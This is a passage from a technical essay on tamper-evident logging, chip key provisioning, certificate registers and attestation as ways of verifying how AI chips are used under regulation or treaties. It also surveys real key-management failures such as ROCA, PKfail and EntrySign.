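The attacker can still delete old entries but can't write convincing replacements. When a log is finished, the machine writes a closing record and erases the last key, so anyone who later shortens the log can't make the new closing record it would need. Deleting the whole file would also be detected, because the trusted machine has a record from the initial exchange that the log exists.

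In Schneier and Kelsey's version, whoever can check the entries can also forge them. This is a drawback for regulation and a bigger one for treaties, because an operator accused of breaking an agreement could claim that the verifier had invented the evidence. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter point out that logging schemes based on shared secrets don't allow public verification. They add that the existing alternatives based on public-key signatures required a lot of computation. A chip could reduce the computation by changing keys less often. For example, it might create a new key pair every day, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then erase the old private key. A verifier could follow these signatures back to the chip's first key, although the chip would still need a secure way to get that key.

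The old key must be unrecoverable. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can erase it irretrievably, but flash storage often leaves stale copies when it overwrites data. The chip would need to keep the current key in memory that retains data through a power cut and that the chip can wipe completely.

Even then, changing keys protects only entries already written. Kelsey later warned, in a message that Travis H. quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes the entry. Schneier and Kelsey note that an attacker in control of the machine could log a fake break-in some hours after the real one to mislead investigators about when it happened.

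### Comparing heads from outside

An operator could give different logs to two governments that monitor the same data centre. If each log is consistent with the heads its recipient already holds, neither government will notice anything wrong. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge in Certificate Transparency that a dishonest log can defeat the auditing they describe by showing different views to different clients, and they leave the remedy outside their specification.

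The governments can catch the operator by comparing the signed heads they hold. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that something went wrong, and any third party can check that proof. If one log is longer, the governments can ask for a consistency proof between the two heads, which the operator can't supply if the logs have diverged. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors circulate heads through a "gossip protocol", or that the party keeping the log publish each head. Not every auditor has to check every head, as long as somebody does, but at least one auditor has to be incorruptible.

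Any outside party that stores heads can serve as a witness, and it doesn't need to see the log. A head with its signature is only about 100 bytes, so this is feasible even for a data centre with no outside network connection. Schneier and Kelsey describe sending the necessary messages by courier on diskettes, or reading a 20-digit shortened hash over the telephone. They considered the shortened hash moderately resistant to targeted forgery, but not to an attacker who can choose both of the messages that have to match. An operator who could prepare two logs in advance might be such an attacker, so it would be safer to read out the full 64-character hash, which is tedious but not difficult.

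In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, two machines can also exchange their latest chain hashes, and each records the other's in its own log. Anyone who rewrites one log then has to rewrite the other as well. This would be more useful between chips that belong to different companies than inside an AI cluster, where the operator owns all the chips and could try to rewind them together.

### Rollback, and counters that only go up

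A chip has to store its current position in the log, and if it uses ordinary storage for this, the operator can roll the log back. Suppose the operator copies the storage at noon on Monday, when the log is at entry 10,000. The chip then spends two days training a prohibited model and accurately records this in 2,880 entries. At noon on Wednesday the operator switches the chip off, restores Monday's copy and switches it back on. The next entry, number 10,001, links correctly to entry 10,000 and carries a genuine signature.

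Chaining doesn't expose the rollback, because both versions of the log are correctly chained. A witness who received a head on Tuesday could expose it. Without a witness, the chip needs memory that the operator can't roll back.

A monotonic counter can reveal that an operator has replaced the log with an older copy. The chip raises the counter by one for each entry and includes the value in the log head. If the operator restores a copy that ends at entry 10,000 when the counter stands at 12,880, the chip can record the mismatch when it restarts, or stop working until someone explains it. A verifier can also ask the chip for the current value. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier send a random number for the chip to include in its signed answer, which prevents the operator from replaying an old one. The verifier then knows that 2,880 entries are missing, though not what they contained.

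There are several ways to build such a counter:

- One-time fuses. The chip burns a tiny fuse for each increment, and nobody can restore it. Baker and colleagues suggest fuses mainly for simple counts, and warn that the range has to be large enough not to run out. A count of one per minute would use up at least 525,600 fuses a year, and a count of one per day only 365. Fuses therefore suit rare events or a daily checkpoint better than individual entries.

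- Replay-protected flash. The storage controller shares a secret key with the processor and keeps its own count of writes. Every write command has to include the current count and a checksum made with the key. The controller rejects a recording of an old command because the count is out of date.

- The Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. This is a standard security chip found on many server boards, and it provides 64-bit counters that can only go up.

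An operator can't reuse a TPM counter's old numbers by deleting the counter and creating a new one. According to *NV Indexes*, a description of the TPM's permanent storage, a new counter's first increment starts from the largest value that any counter on that TPM has ever had, including deleted counters. Suppose the log's counter had reached 40,000. If another counter had reached 90,000, the replacement would continue from 90,000 and the verifier would see a jump. If the log's counter was the highest, the replacement would continue from 40,000 with no visible break. Under the Trusted Computing Group's specification, *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the ordinary deletion command also fails if the counter has an attribute that makes deletion subject to a policy.

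A TPM also counts its own resets and includes this count in its signed statements. If the count rises by three while the log shows only one restart, the operator needs to explain the other two resets. But the reset count returns to zero when someone clears the TPM, so it is weaker evidence than the counters. A TPM on the server board is also outside the AI chip, so the chip needs a secure connection to that particular TPM. Otherwise, the operator could try to substitute another one.

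Each defence covers a different part of the problem:

| Defence | Editing an old entry | Cutting off the end | Showing two versions | Never writing the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chain | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Hash tree, with one verifier keeping heads | Caught | Caught back to the verifier's last head | Missed | Missed |
| Changing keys | Caught, even after a later key theft | Caught if the log has a closing record | Missed | Missed |
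| Several verifiers comparing heads | Caught | Caught back to the last head any of them holds | Caught | Missed |
| Signed chain with a monotonic counter | Caught | Caught | Prevented, unless someone extracts the key | Missed |

### Power cuts, clocks and wear

The chip updates the counter and the log separately, and the power can fail between the two updates. If the chip raises the counter first and then loses power, the log is one entry short when it restarts, which looks the same as a deliberate deletion. If the chip writes the entry first, an operator can cut the power before the counter registers the entry and then remove it.

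Inspectors might reasonably tolerate one missing entry per restart, provided that the chip also keeps a protected count of restarts. If each entry covers one minute, a chip that restarted twice in a month could have lost two minutes of its log, while one that restarted 4,000 times could have lost almost three days, and an inspector should examine it. The chip could also delay the next piece of work until it has updated both the log and the counter, or have enough backup power to finish the update.

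An entry's time is harder to record than its order. A chip normally gets the date from its host computer, which the operator controls. The chip can count clock ticks itself, but only while it has power, so the count can't show whether the chip was off for a minute or a week.

The verifier can supply the missing dates. If it sends the chip a random number at noon and the chip logs it, every later entry must date from after noon. If the verifier receives a head at noon the next day, every entry under that head must already have existed. Baker and colleagues suggest using both methods to date the results of a workload, and they should work equally well for a log. A chip that logs once a minute should make about 1,440 entries between those two times. If there are only 900, the chip was off or not logging for about nine hours.

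Storage also wears out. A memory cell that can withstand 100,000 writes would last only 69 days if the chip updated a counter in it once a minute. Spreading the writes evenly over 100 cells would extend this to 19 years. Saving the counter once an hour instead would make a single cell last more than 11 years, but would let the operator roll back up to an hour of entries.

The chip can close that gap by skipping ahead. If it saves the counter after every 60 entries and then loses power, it restarts at the next multiple of 60. It never reuses a number, but each power cut leaves a jump of up to 60 that looks like missing entries. The verifier must decide how many jumps to accept.

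### HardLog

In *HARDLOG* (2022), Ahmad, Lee and Peinado describe a working device they built to stop hackers from erasing their tracks on ordinary computers. It dealt with several of these problems. Purely tamper-evident logs could show that someone had deleted entries but couldn't restore them, and they raised false alarms after ordinary crashes.

The prototype was a small separate computer that connected to the main machine by USB. It was made from a development board and a solid-state drive for about $120. It stored each incoming entry at a position given by an index that only increased, and the main machine had no command to change or delete stored entries.

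Sending every entry immediately would have been too slow, because the storage devices on Ahmad and colleagues' machines handled up to 78 times as much data per second in large blocks as in small ones. The researchers therefore treated events differently according to how dangerous they were. Before the computer started a program or changed a permission, it had to wait until the device had received the entry for that event and all earlier entries. For more frequent events, such as reading a file, the computer carried on and sent the entries within 15 milliseconds.

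Across eight common programs, the average slowdown was 6.3 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for Linux's standard audit system, which doesn't protect its logs in this way. One of the eight, Redis, a database that generates a huge number of events, ran 48 per cent slower. A log with one entry a minute would put far less load on the hardware.

Only a remote administrator could delete entries. The device had its own key pair and a copy of the administrator's public key, and it accepted deletion commands only over a connection that authenticated both sides. When the storage was almost full, the device stopped accepting entries and the main computer paused any program that would have created more. An attacker therefore couldn't overwrite earlier evidence by flooding the device with junk entries. The design also specified about a second of backup power, enough to save any entries still in memory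 if someone cut the power.

A compute log could use most of HardLog's design, with the verifier taking the administrator's role. For instance, the chip could delay a firmware update until the device had stored an entry about it. But Ahmad and colleagues assumed that the computer was uncompromised until a remote attacker broke in, and they excluded physical attacks. An AI operator would have physical control of the device from the first day. HardLog is good evidence that append-only storage with authenticated deletion is cheap and fast enough to use, but not that such a device would withstand physical tampering by its owner.

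### Showing that nothing is missing

None of these methods detects when the chip fails to write an entry. Baker and colleagues discuss this problem for the workload certificates described earlier and offer four ways to show that the operator has handed over every certificate. An operator could use several of these methods at once.

**Secure storage** holds the protected count of certificates mentioned earlier, though the chip could also store the certificates themselves. The count can include certificates still in progress, so that an operator can't keep one out of the count by stopping a job just before it finishes.

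**Secure memory.** The chip keeps its certificates in ordinary working memory, which is wiped when the power goes off, so the chip must stay switched on. To check that it has, the verifier can send the chip an encrypted password at startup and ask for the password back later. This avoids the need for special storage, but an accidental power failure also destroys the records.

**Compute accounting.** The chip-hours on the certificates have to add up to what the operator's chips could have supplied.

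Under offline licensing, the chip periodically sends out its certificates and restricts its own functions if no confirmation of receipt arrives in time. Certificate Transparency relies on a similar incentive. Laurie and colleagues expect that browsers will eventually reject website certificates that aren't in a public log, which gives issuers a strong reason to log them.

Secure storage, secure memory and offline licensing all depend on the chip running approved firmware. If the operator starts the chip with other firmware, it may produce no certificate, keep no count and enforce no restriction, unless the hardware separately counts the time it spends outside approved firmware. Compute accounting is less vulnerable to this because it starts from the number of chips, which the verifier can establish without the log.

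Take 1,000 chips over 30 days. Together they have 720,000 chip-hours, and the operator has to account for all of them:

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total: 1,000 chips × 30 days × 24 hours | 720,000 |
| Certificates for training | 210,000 |
| Certificates for serving users | 430,000 |
| Confirmed out of service | 51,200 |
| Unexplained | 28,800 |

The unexplained hours are 4 per cent of the total. At 10^15 operations per second, they could have supplied about 10^23 operations, or 1 per cent of the EU's threshold of 10^25. A regulator might reasonably accept that gap. For 10,000 chips over ninety days, the same 4 per cent would be about 3 × 10^24 operations, nearly a third of the threshold. The acceptable gap therefore has to be a fixed amount of computing, not a percentage.

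An operator can hide a gap by exaggerating how long its declared jobs took. Chip-hours leave plenty of room for this, because according to Baker and colleagues a chip may use anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its capacity, depending on the work. One of their solutions is to give the operator credit only for the hours that an efficient version of the job would have needed:

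chip-hours accounted for = verified operations ÷ (maximum operations per hour × expected utilisation)

Suppose the verifier confirms that the training in the table used 1.8 × 10^23 operations, and expects well-written code to achieve 50 per cent utilisation. At that rate, one chip performs 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the training accounts for 100,000 chip-hours, not 210,000. The unexplained total rises from 28,800 to 138,800 chip-hours. The operator may have been hiding something, or its engineers may have written slow code. Baker and colleagues accept that estimates of the best achievable utilisation may have wide margins of error.

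The operator can also inflate the number of operations. It might claim to have run the same job more often than it did, submit code full of useless calculations that it never carried out, or declare that a large model produced answers that it had predicted with a method that needs less compute. Baker and colleagues propose looking for duplicate jobs, checking the code for unused calculations, and requiring the operator to reproduce the model's intermediate results. They expect the padded code to be the hardest to deal with.

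## How each device gets its key, and who vouches for it

If the key that signed an operator's log belongs to a program on the operator's server instead of a chip, the entire log could be false even if it has no gaps, its counter matches the last entry, and its heads agree in every capital that holds them. The signatures won't reveal this, because software can do the same arithmetic as a chip. The verifier has to rely on whoever certified that the key belonged to a chip, and on the key never having been copied.

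### Where the secret comes from

A chip's keys usually all derive from one secret number, which the chip gets at the factory. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies an open-source root of trust that companies can build into processors and AI chips. It allows three ways of producing the secret number. Factory equipment can generate the number and inject it into the chip, the chip can generate it internally, or the chip can combine its own random number with one from the factory.

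With injection, the factory has every chip's secret at least for a moment, and anyone who kept a copy of the secrets could sign logs for all those chips. CHIPS Alliance also advises vendors to consider whether the equipment could write the same secret into several chips. An operator with two such chips could do its declared work on one, log it honestly, and train a hidden model on the other. Examining either chip on its own wouldn't reveal that they share a secret.

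If the chip generates the number itself, nobody else needs to see it. Caliptra's permanent boot code checks that the chip is in its manufacturing state, reads the built-in random number generator and passes the result on for burning into fuses. A dishonest designer could still add a hidden route for copying the number, or a generator whose output only looks random. Caliptra keeps the number in the fuses in scrambled form, but the key that unscrambles it is built into the design of a whole class of chips, so the designer probably has it.

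Some chips derive the secret from physical variation in the silicon instead of storing it. A circuit called a physical unclonable function measures features that differ from chip to chip, such as which way each memory cell tends to settle when the power comes on. The chip repeats the measurement at every start, using stored correction data to cancel out small changes due to temperature and age. The fuses hold no secret while the chip is off. But someone has to set up the circuit at the factory, and if a test mode reveals the measurements, that person could copy the secret.

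| Source of the secret | Who could have a copy | Other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Injected by the factory | Anyone with access to the injection equipment or its records | Two chips can receive the same secret |
| Generated on the chip | A designer who added a hidden way to read it | A poor generator makes the secret guessable |
| Combined from both | Someone who obtained both numbers | The factory's number helps only if it stays secret |
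| Derived from physical variation | Anyone who could read the measurements during set-up | Measurements drift, so the chip needs correction data |

The combined method looks best for a disputed log. The vendor and the verifier could each supply a number, and the secret would be safe unless the operator learned both.

### Keys that change with the firmware

Chips that follow the DICE standard (Device Identifier Composition Engine), from the Trusted Computing Group, don't use the factory secret to sign everyday messages. They derive a series of keys from it, one for each stage of start-up. In Caliptra, the process goes roughly like this:

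1. When the power comes on, the hardware unscrambles the factory secret, derives the chip's permanent identity key from it, and wipes the secret from working memory.

2. The chip derives a further identity key, which also depends on a random value that the owner can burn into the chip after delivery.

3. The boot code hashes the first piece of firmware and derives a new secret: s₁ = F(s₀, hash of the first firmware, security state). Here s₀ is the secret behind the owner's identity key, F is a one-way function, and the security state includes, for example, whether someone has unlocked debugging.

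4. The first firmware hashes the main firmware and derives s₂ = F(s₁, hash of the main firmware). It passes on s₂ but keeps s₁ to itself.

Each secret produces a key pair. Changing one byte of the main firmware changes s₂ and its key pair, so altered firmware can't sign with the genuine version's key, even on the same chip.

Deriving the key from the firmware's hash also helps after a break-in. If an attacker exploits a bug in the main firmware and steals its key, fixing the bug changes the firmware's hash, so the chip derives a new key that the attacker doesn't have. The fix doesn't help if the attacker also obtained the factory secret, because the chip derives every later key from it.

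A compute log would have to handle a new signing key at every firmware update. The last entry under the old firmware could record the new version, so the verifier knows which key to expect next.

The owner's random value in step 2 protects against someone who stole the factory secret before delivery, because the thief can't calculate the owner's new key without that value. CHIPS Alliance expects the owner to have the chip burn in the value when the chip arrives, register the resulting key, and from then on refuse any other owner key that the factory identity certifies.

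But in a compute log the owner is the operator, the party under suspicion. Caliptra has room for two such values of 16 bytes each. If the operator left one space empty at registration and filled it a year later, the chip would get a new identity with a valid certificate and no history. A verifier would therefore want to watch the operator fill both spaces, or record which were empty and ask the operator to explain any later change.

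The DICE standard deliberately leaves many details open, including how the secret gets into the chip and how the derived keys get certificates. This is why Google's *Open Profile for DICE* was necessary. A verifier has to ask about those details for each type of chip that uses DICE.

### Certificates and the register

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device. In Caliptra, the vendor's certificate authority signs a certificate for the chip's permanent identity key. That key signs one for the owner's identity key, which signs one for the first firmware's key, which signs one for the main firmware's key. The verifier starts from the signature on the log and works back through these certificates to the vendor's key, which it must already have from a reliable source.

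The certificate chain shows that the vendor vouches for the key, but not how many other chips there are or who owns them, so the verifier also needs a register of chips. Each entry might hold the chip's public keys, serial number, owner and site, and whether it is in use, under repair or scrapped.

Caliptra also lets an owner run a certificate authority that issues further certificates for the chip's keys. A verifier could do the same, certifying each chip it had inspected and accepting logs only from those chips.

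### A perfect log from a chip that doesn't exist

CHIPS Alliance requires that nobody be able to alter a chip's permanent identity outside manufacturing, impersonate it, clone it into another chip, or extract its private key. It acknowledges that the first version of Caliptra didn't fully meet these requirements on its own. To get a certificate, the chip sends the vendor's certificate authority a request containing its public key. Someone between the two could submit a request with their own key instead, and the authority would certify that key.

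In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s, about a third of the chips would be enough for an undisclosed run above the EU's threshold. If an accomplice at the factory swapped the certificate requests for 3,300 of them, the certificates would belong to keys held in software, and the real keys would never reach the register. While the chips trained an undisclosed model, the software could write 3,300 logs describing three months of serving users. It could increase a simulated counter, link every entry correctly and deliver each log head on time. The defences against editing, deletion and rollback would not detect the fraud, because the logs were false when written and have not been altered since.

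The verifier might still catch the operator by checking the work itself. If the logs describe answering users, there should be real answers to match, and the operator would need to produce some of them. The regulator could also go to a rack and ask a particular chip to sign a random number. But if the chip is still connected to the network, it could pass the request to the software and return the reply.

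Caliptra's second version protects the integrity of the certificate request, which makes the request harder to swap. It doesn't secure the rest of the production line. CHIPS Alliance treats operational security during manufacturing as critical, but leaves it outside the specification.

### Guarding the moment of certification

The vendor could create its authority's key in a witnessed ceremony, a scripted procedure in which several people have to take part and outsiders watch or review a recording. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, does this for the key at the top of the domain name system. Witnesses can confirm that the key was generated inside a secure device and that nobody took a copy, but they can't vouch for the thousands of certificates the authority signs afterwards.

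For those, the vendor could record every certificate in a public hash tree, as issuers of website certificates do. A verifier would refuse any certificate missing from the tree, and could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips produced. If the factory shipped 45,000 chips in a month and the authority signed 48,300 certificates, somebody would have to explain the extra 3,300. An equipment fault might have made the factory certify some chips twice.

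Counting certificates wouldn't expose swapped requests, because there would still be one per chip. The verifier would have to test whether finished chips hold their registered keys, with each chip connected only to the verifier's equipment. Few tests would be needed. If 3,300 chips out of 45,000 had swapped keys, a random sample of 60 would have about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. At the operator's data centre, where a third of the chips are affected, a sample of 12 would be enough. It would be harder to ensure that nobody could influence the choice of sample or relay the answers.

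A certificate could also require signatures from several parties, such as the vendor, the foundry that made the chip and a government on each side. A forger would then need every signer to cooperate or be deceived. The extra signatures add little if every party signs whatever arrives from the same factory computer, so each would need its own evidence. For example, the foundry might check the chip's serial number, and each government might test a sample of keys.

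States that don't trust each other could also keep separate copies of the register and compare them regularly by exchanging a signed hash of the whole register. If a chip vanished from one copy, the other state would notice. This protects the register against later changes, but not against a false entry that both states accepted at the start.

### TSMC's records

A register needs an independent count of how many chips exist. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip production is highly concentrated, with Nvidia designing the chips and TSMC fabricating them in Taiwan. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*, Cankaya (writing as nacicankaya) argues that TSMC's production records could provide the count.

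Modern chips carry an identifier that typically encodes the production lot, the wafer (the silicon disc that the factory cuts into chips) and the chip's position on the wafer. The factory burns this identifier into fuses before packaging the chip. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Someone could corrupt the identifier by blowing more fuses, but couldn't change it to a value of their choice without rebuilding part of the circuit.

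Cankaya proposes that TSMC arrange these identifiers in a hash tree and publish only the root each time it adds a batch, so that even the size of the batch could stay secret. An investigator who later obtained the records could detect any change made since publication.

Cankaya's main concern is insiders. In December 2025, American authorities shut down a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China with falsified documents. A few months earlier, Taiwanese authorities had detained three people for allegedly stealing secrets about TSMC's manufacturing process. An employee with access to the database could help smugglers by deleting the records of chips they had diverted. Cankaya wants TSMC to publish soon, because a record that predates a dispute is more credible than one that appears during it. He infers from how the industry works that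 TSMC has such records, without confirmation from the company.

The original record might be false. Cankaya finds this scenario contrived, because a government would have had to arrange secret production before it had much reason to, and pressure TSMC into cooperating without any outsider noticing or whistleblower exposing it. This argument is fairly persuasive for chips that already exist, but much less so for chips made after a treaty has been proposed, when a government would have a strong reason to keep some production out of the record.

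The proposal also doesn't stop the attack with software keys. A serial number isn't secret, so an accomplice could put a real chip's number on a certificate for a false key. To prevent this, each record would have to include the chip's public key as well as its number, but TSMC may never see that key, since the vendor can certify it later in production. Chips that fail testing create another loophole. If someone lists a dead chip as working and then destroys it, its number can be assigned to a key held in software and the totals will still match. To detect this, an auditor would have to examine the scrap as well as the finished chips.

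### Keys that failed in practice

So far these attacks on compute logs are hypothetical, but companies have made serious mistakes with the keys of ordinary computers.

A chip that generates its own keys, as recommended, can still produce weak ones. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described a flaw, now known as ROCA, in a software library from the chipmaker Infineon. The library created key pairs for RSA, a common signature method, from too narrow a range of possible values. An attacker needed only the public key to calculate the private one, according to CERT/CC's *Infineon RSA library does not properly generate RSA key pairs* (2017). *Public disclosure*, by CRoCS, the research group that discovered the flaw, states that the attack was practical for keys of 1,024 and 2,048 bits and that chips made as early as 2012 were affected. Three weeks after its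 first advisory, CERT-EU added in *RSA Key Generation Prone to Factorization Attack* (2017) that others had reported more efficient versions of the attack.

The flawed chips had gone into security tokens, smartcards and, as SecurityWeek reported, Estonia's national identity cards. Microsoft, Google, HP and other companies issued updates. An update can correct how a device generates its next key, but the old key stays weak, so the owner has to create a new one and get it certified. In a log, every old entry signed with the weak key would also be in doubt, unless a witness already held a copy of the entry. Elliptic-curve keys, which Caliptra uses, weren't affected.

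The PKfail case was cruder. The start-up firmware on most PCs and servers has a master key, the Platform Key, that controls which software secure boot accepts. American Megatrends, which supplies such firmware, gave computer makers test keys that they were supposed to replace. Many didn't, although the certificates were marked "DO NOT TRUST". One of the private keys ended up on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, in a file protected by a four-character password.

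Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem* found untrusted keys in more than 10 per cent of tens of thousands of firmware images dating from May 2012 to June 2024. It identified 22 different keys and listed almost 900 affected models. According to a timeline by Binarly, a public advisory had already described test keys in production devices in 2016.

Binarly then invited the public to upload firmware for checking. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reported that 791 of 10,095 images (7.8 per cent) had untrusted keys. The affected images came from medical devices, cash machines and voting machines, among others. People chose which files to submit, so the percentage isn't a reliable estimate for all devices, but it is close to the original finding.

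The usual fix was a firmware update with a new key. CERT/CC also pointed users to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test key. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports no affected devices among that year's releases as of May 2025.

Other leaks were harder to fix. A 2023 breach at the computer maker MSI exposed four private keys for Intel's Boot Guard, which checks start-up firmware, and affected 116 devices. A hash of the approved key is burned into the hardware, and the maker can't easily change it after the device has shipped. Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked Boot Guard keys in use in 2025.

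AMD's flaw, EntrySign, was in how its processors checked microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor that determine how it carries out each command. The processors were supposed to accept only microcode that AMD had signed. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the Google researchers who found the cause. AMD had replaced a proper hash function with a function designed for a different purpose, which is secure only while its key stays secret. Every processor needed the same key, so extracting it from one would compromise them all. The key was also an example published in a US government standard, and AMD had used it from its first generation of Zen processors until at least the fourth.

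Google's researchers forged microcode that the processors accepted as genuine. AMD warned that an attacker could use this to break the protection of confidential virtual machines, which are meant to be safe even from the server's owner. The attacker needs administrator rights, which are a significant obstacle in most settings, but an operator falsifying its own log already has them.

Google reported the flaw in September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix in December. The fix replaced the checking method with a secure hash function, and AMD let customers of confidential virtual machines confirm the repair through attestation. The repair spread slowly. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected, and explains that a complete fix requires new start-up firmware from each computer's manufacturer, not just an operating system update. An operator who wanted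 to keep the flaw could choose not to install the fix, so a verifier would have to require proof of the update before accepting further entries.

### Revocation and replacement

After a leak, the verifier has to stop accepting the affected key. This is hard for a chip's permanent identity, because Caliptra's certificates for it run until the end of 9999 and the chip can't generate a replacement identity. CHIPS Alliance recommends that the vendor run an online service for checking whether a certificate is still valid. The owner's identity keys have no such service, so owners can either keep a list of the keys they accept or revoke a certificate authority higher up the chain.

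An approved list is the better choice for a verifier, who in any case needs to know exactly which chips exist. Revoking an authority invalidates every chip it certified, though a vendor could limit the damage by using a separate authority for each production batch.

Vendors also need a way to revoke the keys that approve firmware. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra has fuses that mark individual vendor keys as revoked, with four bits for elliptic-curve keys. The vendor can use them to revoke a leaked key on chips already in use, which makers of computers with Boot Guard can't easily do.

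An operator whose log contained evidence of a forbidden training run might also exploit revocation by leaking the chip's key on purpose and claiming that somebody else had forged the entries. Revocation should therefore have a date. Entries under heads that a witness received before that date would remain valid, and only later or unwitnessed entries would be in doubt.

Repairs give an operator another chance to discard a log it wants to hide. If 5 per cent of 10,000 chips failed each year, the register would record 500 replacements, and an operator could hide the replacement of a few working chips among them. The operator could be required to hand over a chip's final log head before removing it, and the register could link the old entry to the replacement. If the same chip comes back, the verifier shouldn't assume that its key is still secret. CHIPS Alliance warns that the owner's random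 value doesn't protect against someone who obtains the fuse data after the owner has burned in the value, for example while the chip is away for repair. A returned chip may also have no room left for a new value.

### Signatures for the long term

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate an elliptic-curve private key from the public one. Nobody has built one yet, but a treaty log may be needed to settle a dispute in twenty years, and by then someone might be able to forge entries with today's dates. Caliptra's second version added ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). Each certificate carries both an ML-DSA signature and an elliptic-curve one. A verifier who requires both is also protected if researchers find a weakness in either method, as happened with Infineon's RSA keys.

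The main drawback of ML-DSA is the size of its keys and signatures. In ML-DSA-87, the version Caliptra uses, a signature is 4,627 bytes and a public key is 2,592, while Caliptra's elliptic-curve signatures are 96 bytes. The four certificates that lead from the chip's permanent identity to its main firmware would need about 29 KB for the ML-DSA keys and signatures, compared with less than 1 KB for the elliptic-curve ones. The extra size hardly matters because the verifier downloads these certificates only occasionally.

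Signature size matters more if the chip signs every entry. The 200-byte entry described earlier included a 64-byte signature. With both of Caliptra's signatures, it would grow to about 4,860 bytes. At one entry a minute, a year of entries would grow from 105 MB to about 2.6 GB per chip, or from 1 TB to 26 TB for 10,000 chips. The easy solution is to sign one log head an hour instead of every entry, which brings the yearly total back to about 113 MB per chip. The operator could then tamper with up to an hour of entries before the next signature covered them.

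Heads that witnesses have already stored need less protection. Quantum computers are much less of a threat to hash functions, so a forger couldn't build a different log that matches an old head, even with the chip's private key.

### When the verifier doesn't trust the vendor

Most of these remedies assume that the vendor is careless or has a few corrupt employees. A vendor working with the operator could certify any key, keep copies of the factory secrets, and build chips that leak their keys.

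Publishing the design helps only partly. Anyone can read Caliptra's design, but they can't tell from it what the factory made. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an unsolved research problem.

Rival states could at least take the certifying power away from the vendor. Petrie and Aarne want chips to accept rule changes only when enough of the parties named in advance have approved them. Certificates could require the same kind of approval, with each state testing its own sample of chips before it signs. Each of two states could also enter its own value in one of Caliptra's spaces for owner values. A vendor that had kept a copy of the factory secret would still lack both values. But each state would have to be sure that it was giving its value to a real chip and not to software that already had the secret, and even a properly chosen value can't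 protect the key if the chip was designed to leak it.

A verifier might prefer to put the key in a separate device that it helped to build, and attach that device to the AI chip. The vendor would then no longer control the signing key. Some versions of Petrie and Aarne's separate processor could fit existing hardware. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that an added device is easier to separate from the AI chip than one built into it, and that someone could divert chips from the supply chain before the device is attached. The verifier could therefore be sure that the key was genuine without knowing which chip, if any, the device was attached to.

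## How a chip proves its firmware and mode, and what current AI chips report

A chip with a genuine key can still sign a false log if it is running the wrong firmware, or if someone has used debug mode to change its memory. So before relying on a log, the verifier needs the chip to attest to its firmware and mode. One standard way to do this is SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a set of messages that one device can use to request information from another. The *SPDM Specification*, from the industry standards body DMTF, describes the exchange in detail. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made it an international standard.

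### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the regulator wants to check one of the operator's chips at noon.

1. Challenge. The verifier sends a random 32-byte number, so that the operator can't replay an old answer.

2. Measurements. The chip replies with a series of blocks, each describing one part of its state, such as the hash of its permanent boot code, the hash of its updatable firmware, its settings or its mode.

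3. Signature. The chip signs the whole exchange, including the random number, the measurements and the opening messages in which the two sides agreed on their algorithms. If anyone in between changes a message, the signature won't verify.

4. Certificate check. The verifier follows the certificates from the signing key back to a vendor key it already trusts, and looks the chip up in the register.

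5. Comparison. The verifier compares each measurement with a reference value, which is the hash that approved firmware should produce. This normally comes from the vendor.

6. Verdict. The verifier accepts the chip, rejects it or investigates. A chip might have genuine firmware that is three versions old and has a known flaw, so the verifier needs a rule for such cases. SPDM has a field for a security version number, which vendors typically raise when they fix a flaw, and the verifier can set a minimum.

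A device may support measurements without being able to sign them. A verifier can request measurements several times and ask for a signature only on the last response. That signature also covers the earlier responses, but only if the two sides exchanged no other kind of message in between. DMTF advises verifiers to check the signature before using any of the measurements.

A fresh signature can also cover old measurements. Some devices can't measure their firmware again on request, so they may repeat values from the last start-up. Each device declares whether it can, and if it can't, the verifier has to reset it to get fresh measurements.

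### The hours between attestations

An attestation shows only the chip's state at the time it is made. Suppose the verifier challenges all 10,000 chips in a cluster at noon each day. A few minutes later, the operator could restart them with older signed firmware that doesn't keep a log, train a hidden model, and restore the approved firmware half an hour before the next challenge. Every attestation would be correct, but the operator would have about 23 hours a day for the hidden run. At 40 per cent of full speed, the cluster would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month.

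Unpredictable challenges would make this harder. If they come at random moments, once an hour on average, a chip that runs the wrong firmware for three hours has about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding them all. But the verifier needs a permanent connection to the data centre and a rule for chips that don't respond.

A log can cover the periods between attestation challenges, so fewer challenges are needed, if the chip ties each attestation to the log. At every start-up, before accepting any work, the chip would write an entry with its firmware hash, mode and restart count. It would also include its current log head in every signed attestation. Otherwise, the operator could present a genuine attestation alongside a log that another program wrote.

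Suppose the log's head is at entry 10,000 at noon on Monday and at entry 11,440 at noon on Tuesday. The operator supplies a consistency proof between the two heads, the measurements match both times, and a protected restart count hasn't changed. Then the same firmware probably ran the whole time. If the operator had switched to the older firmware and back, the count would have risen by at least two.

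This method assumes that nobody tampers with the firmware while it is running. An attacker could exploit a flaw on Monday afternoon and restore the original code before Tuesday's challenge without restarting the chip, and measurements taken at start-up wouldn't reveal the change.

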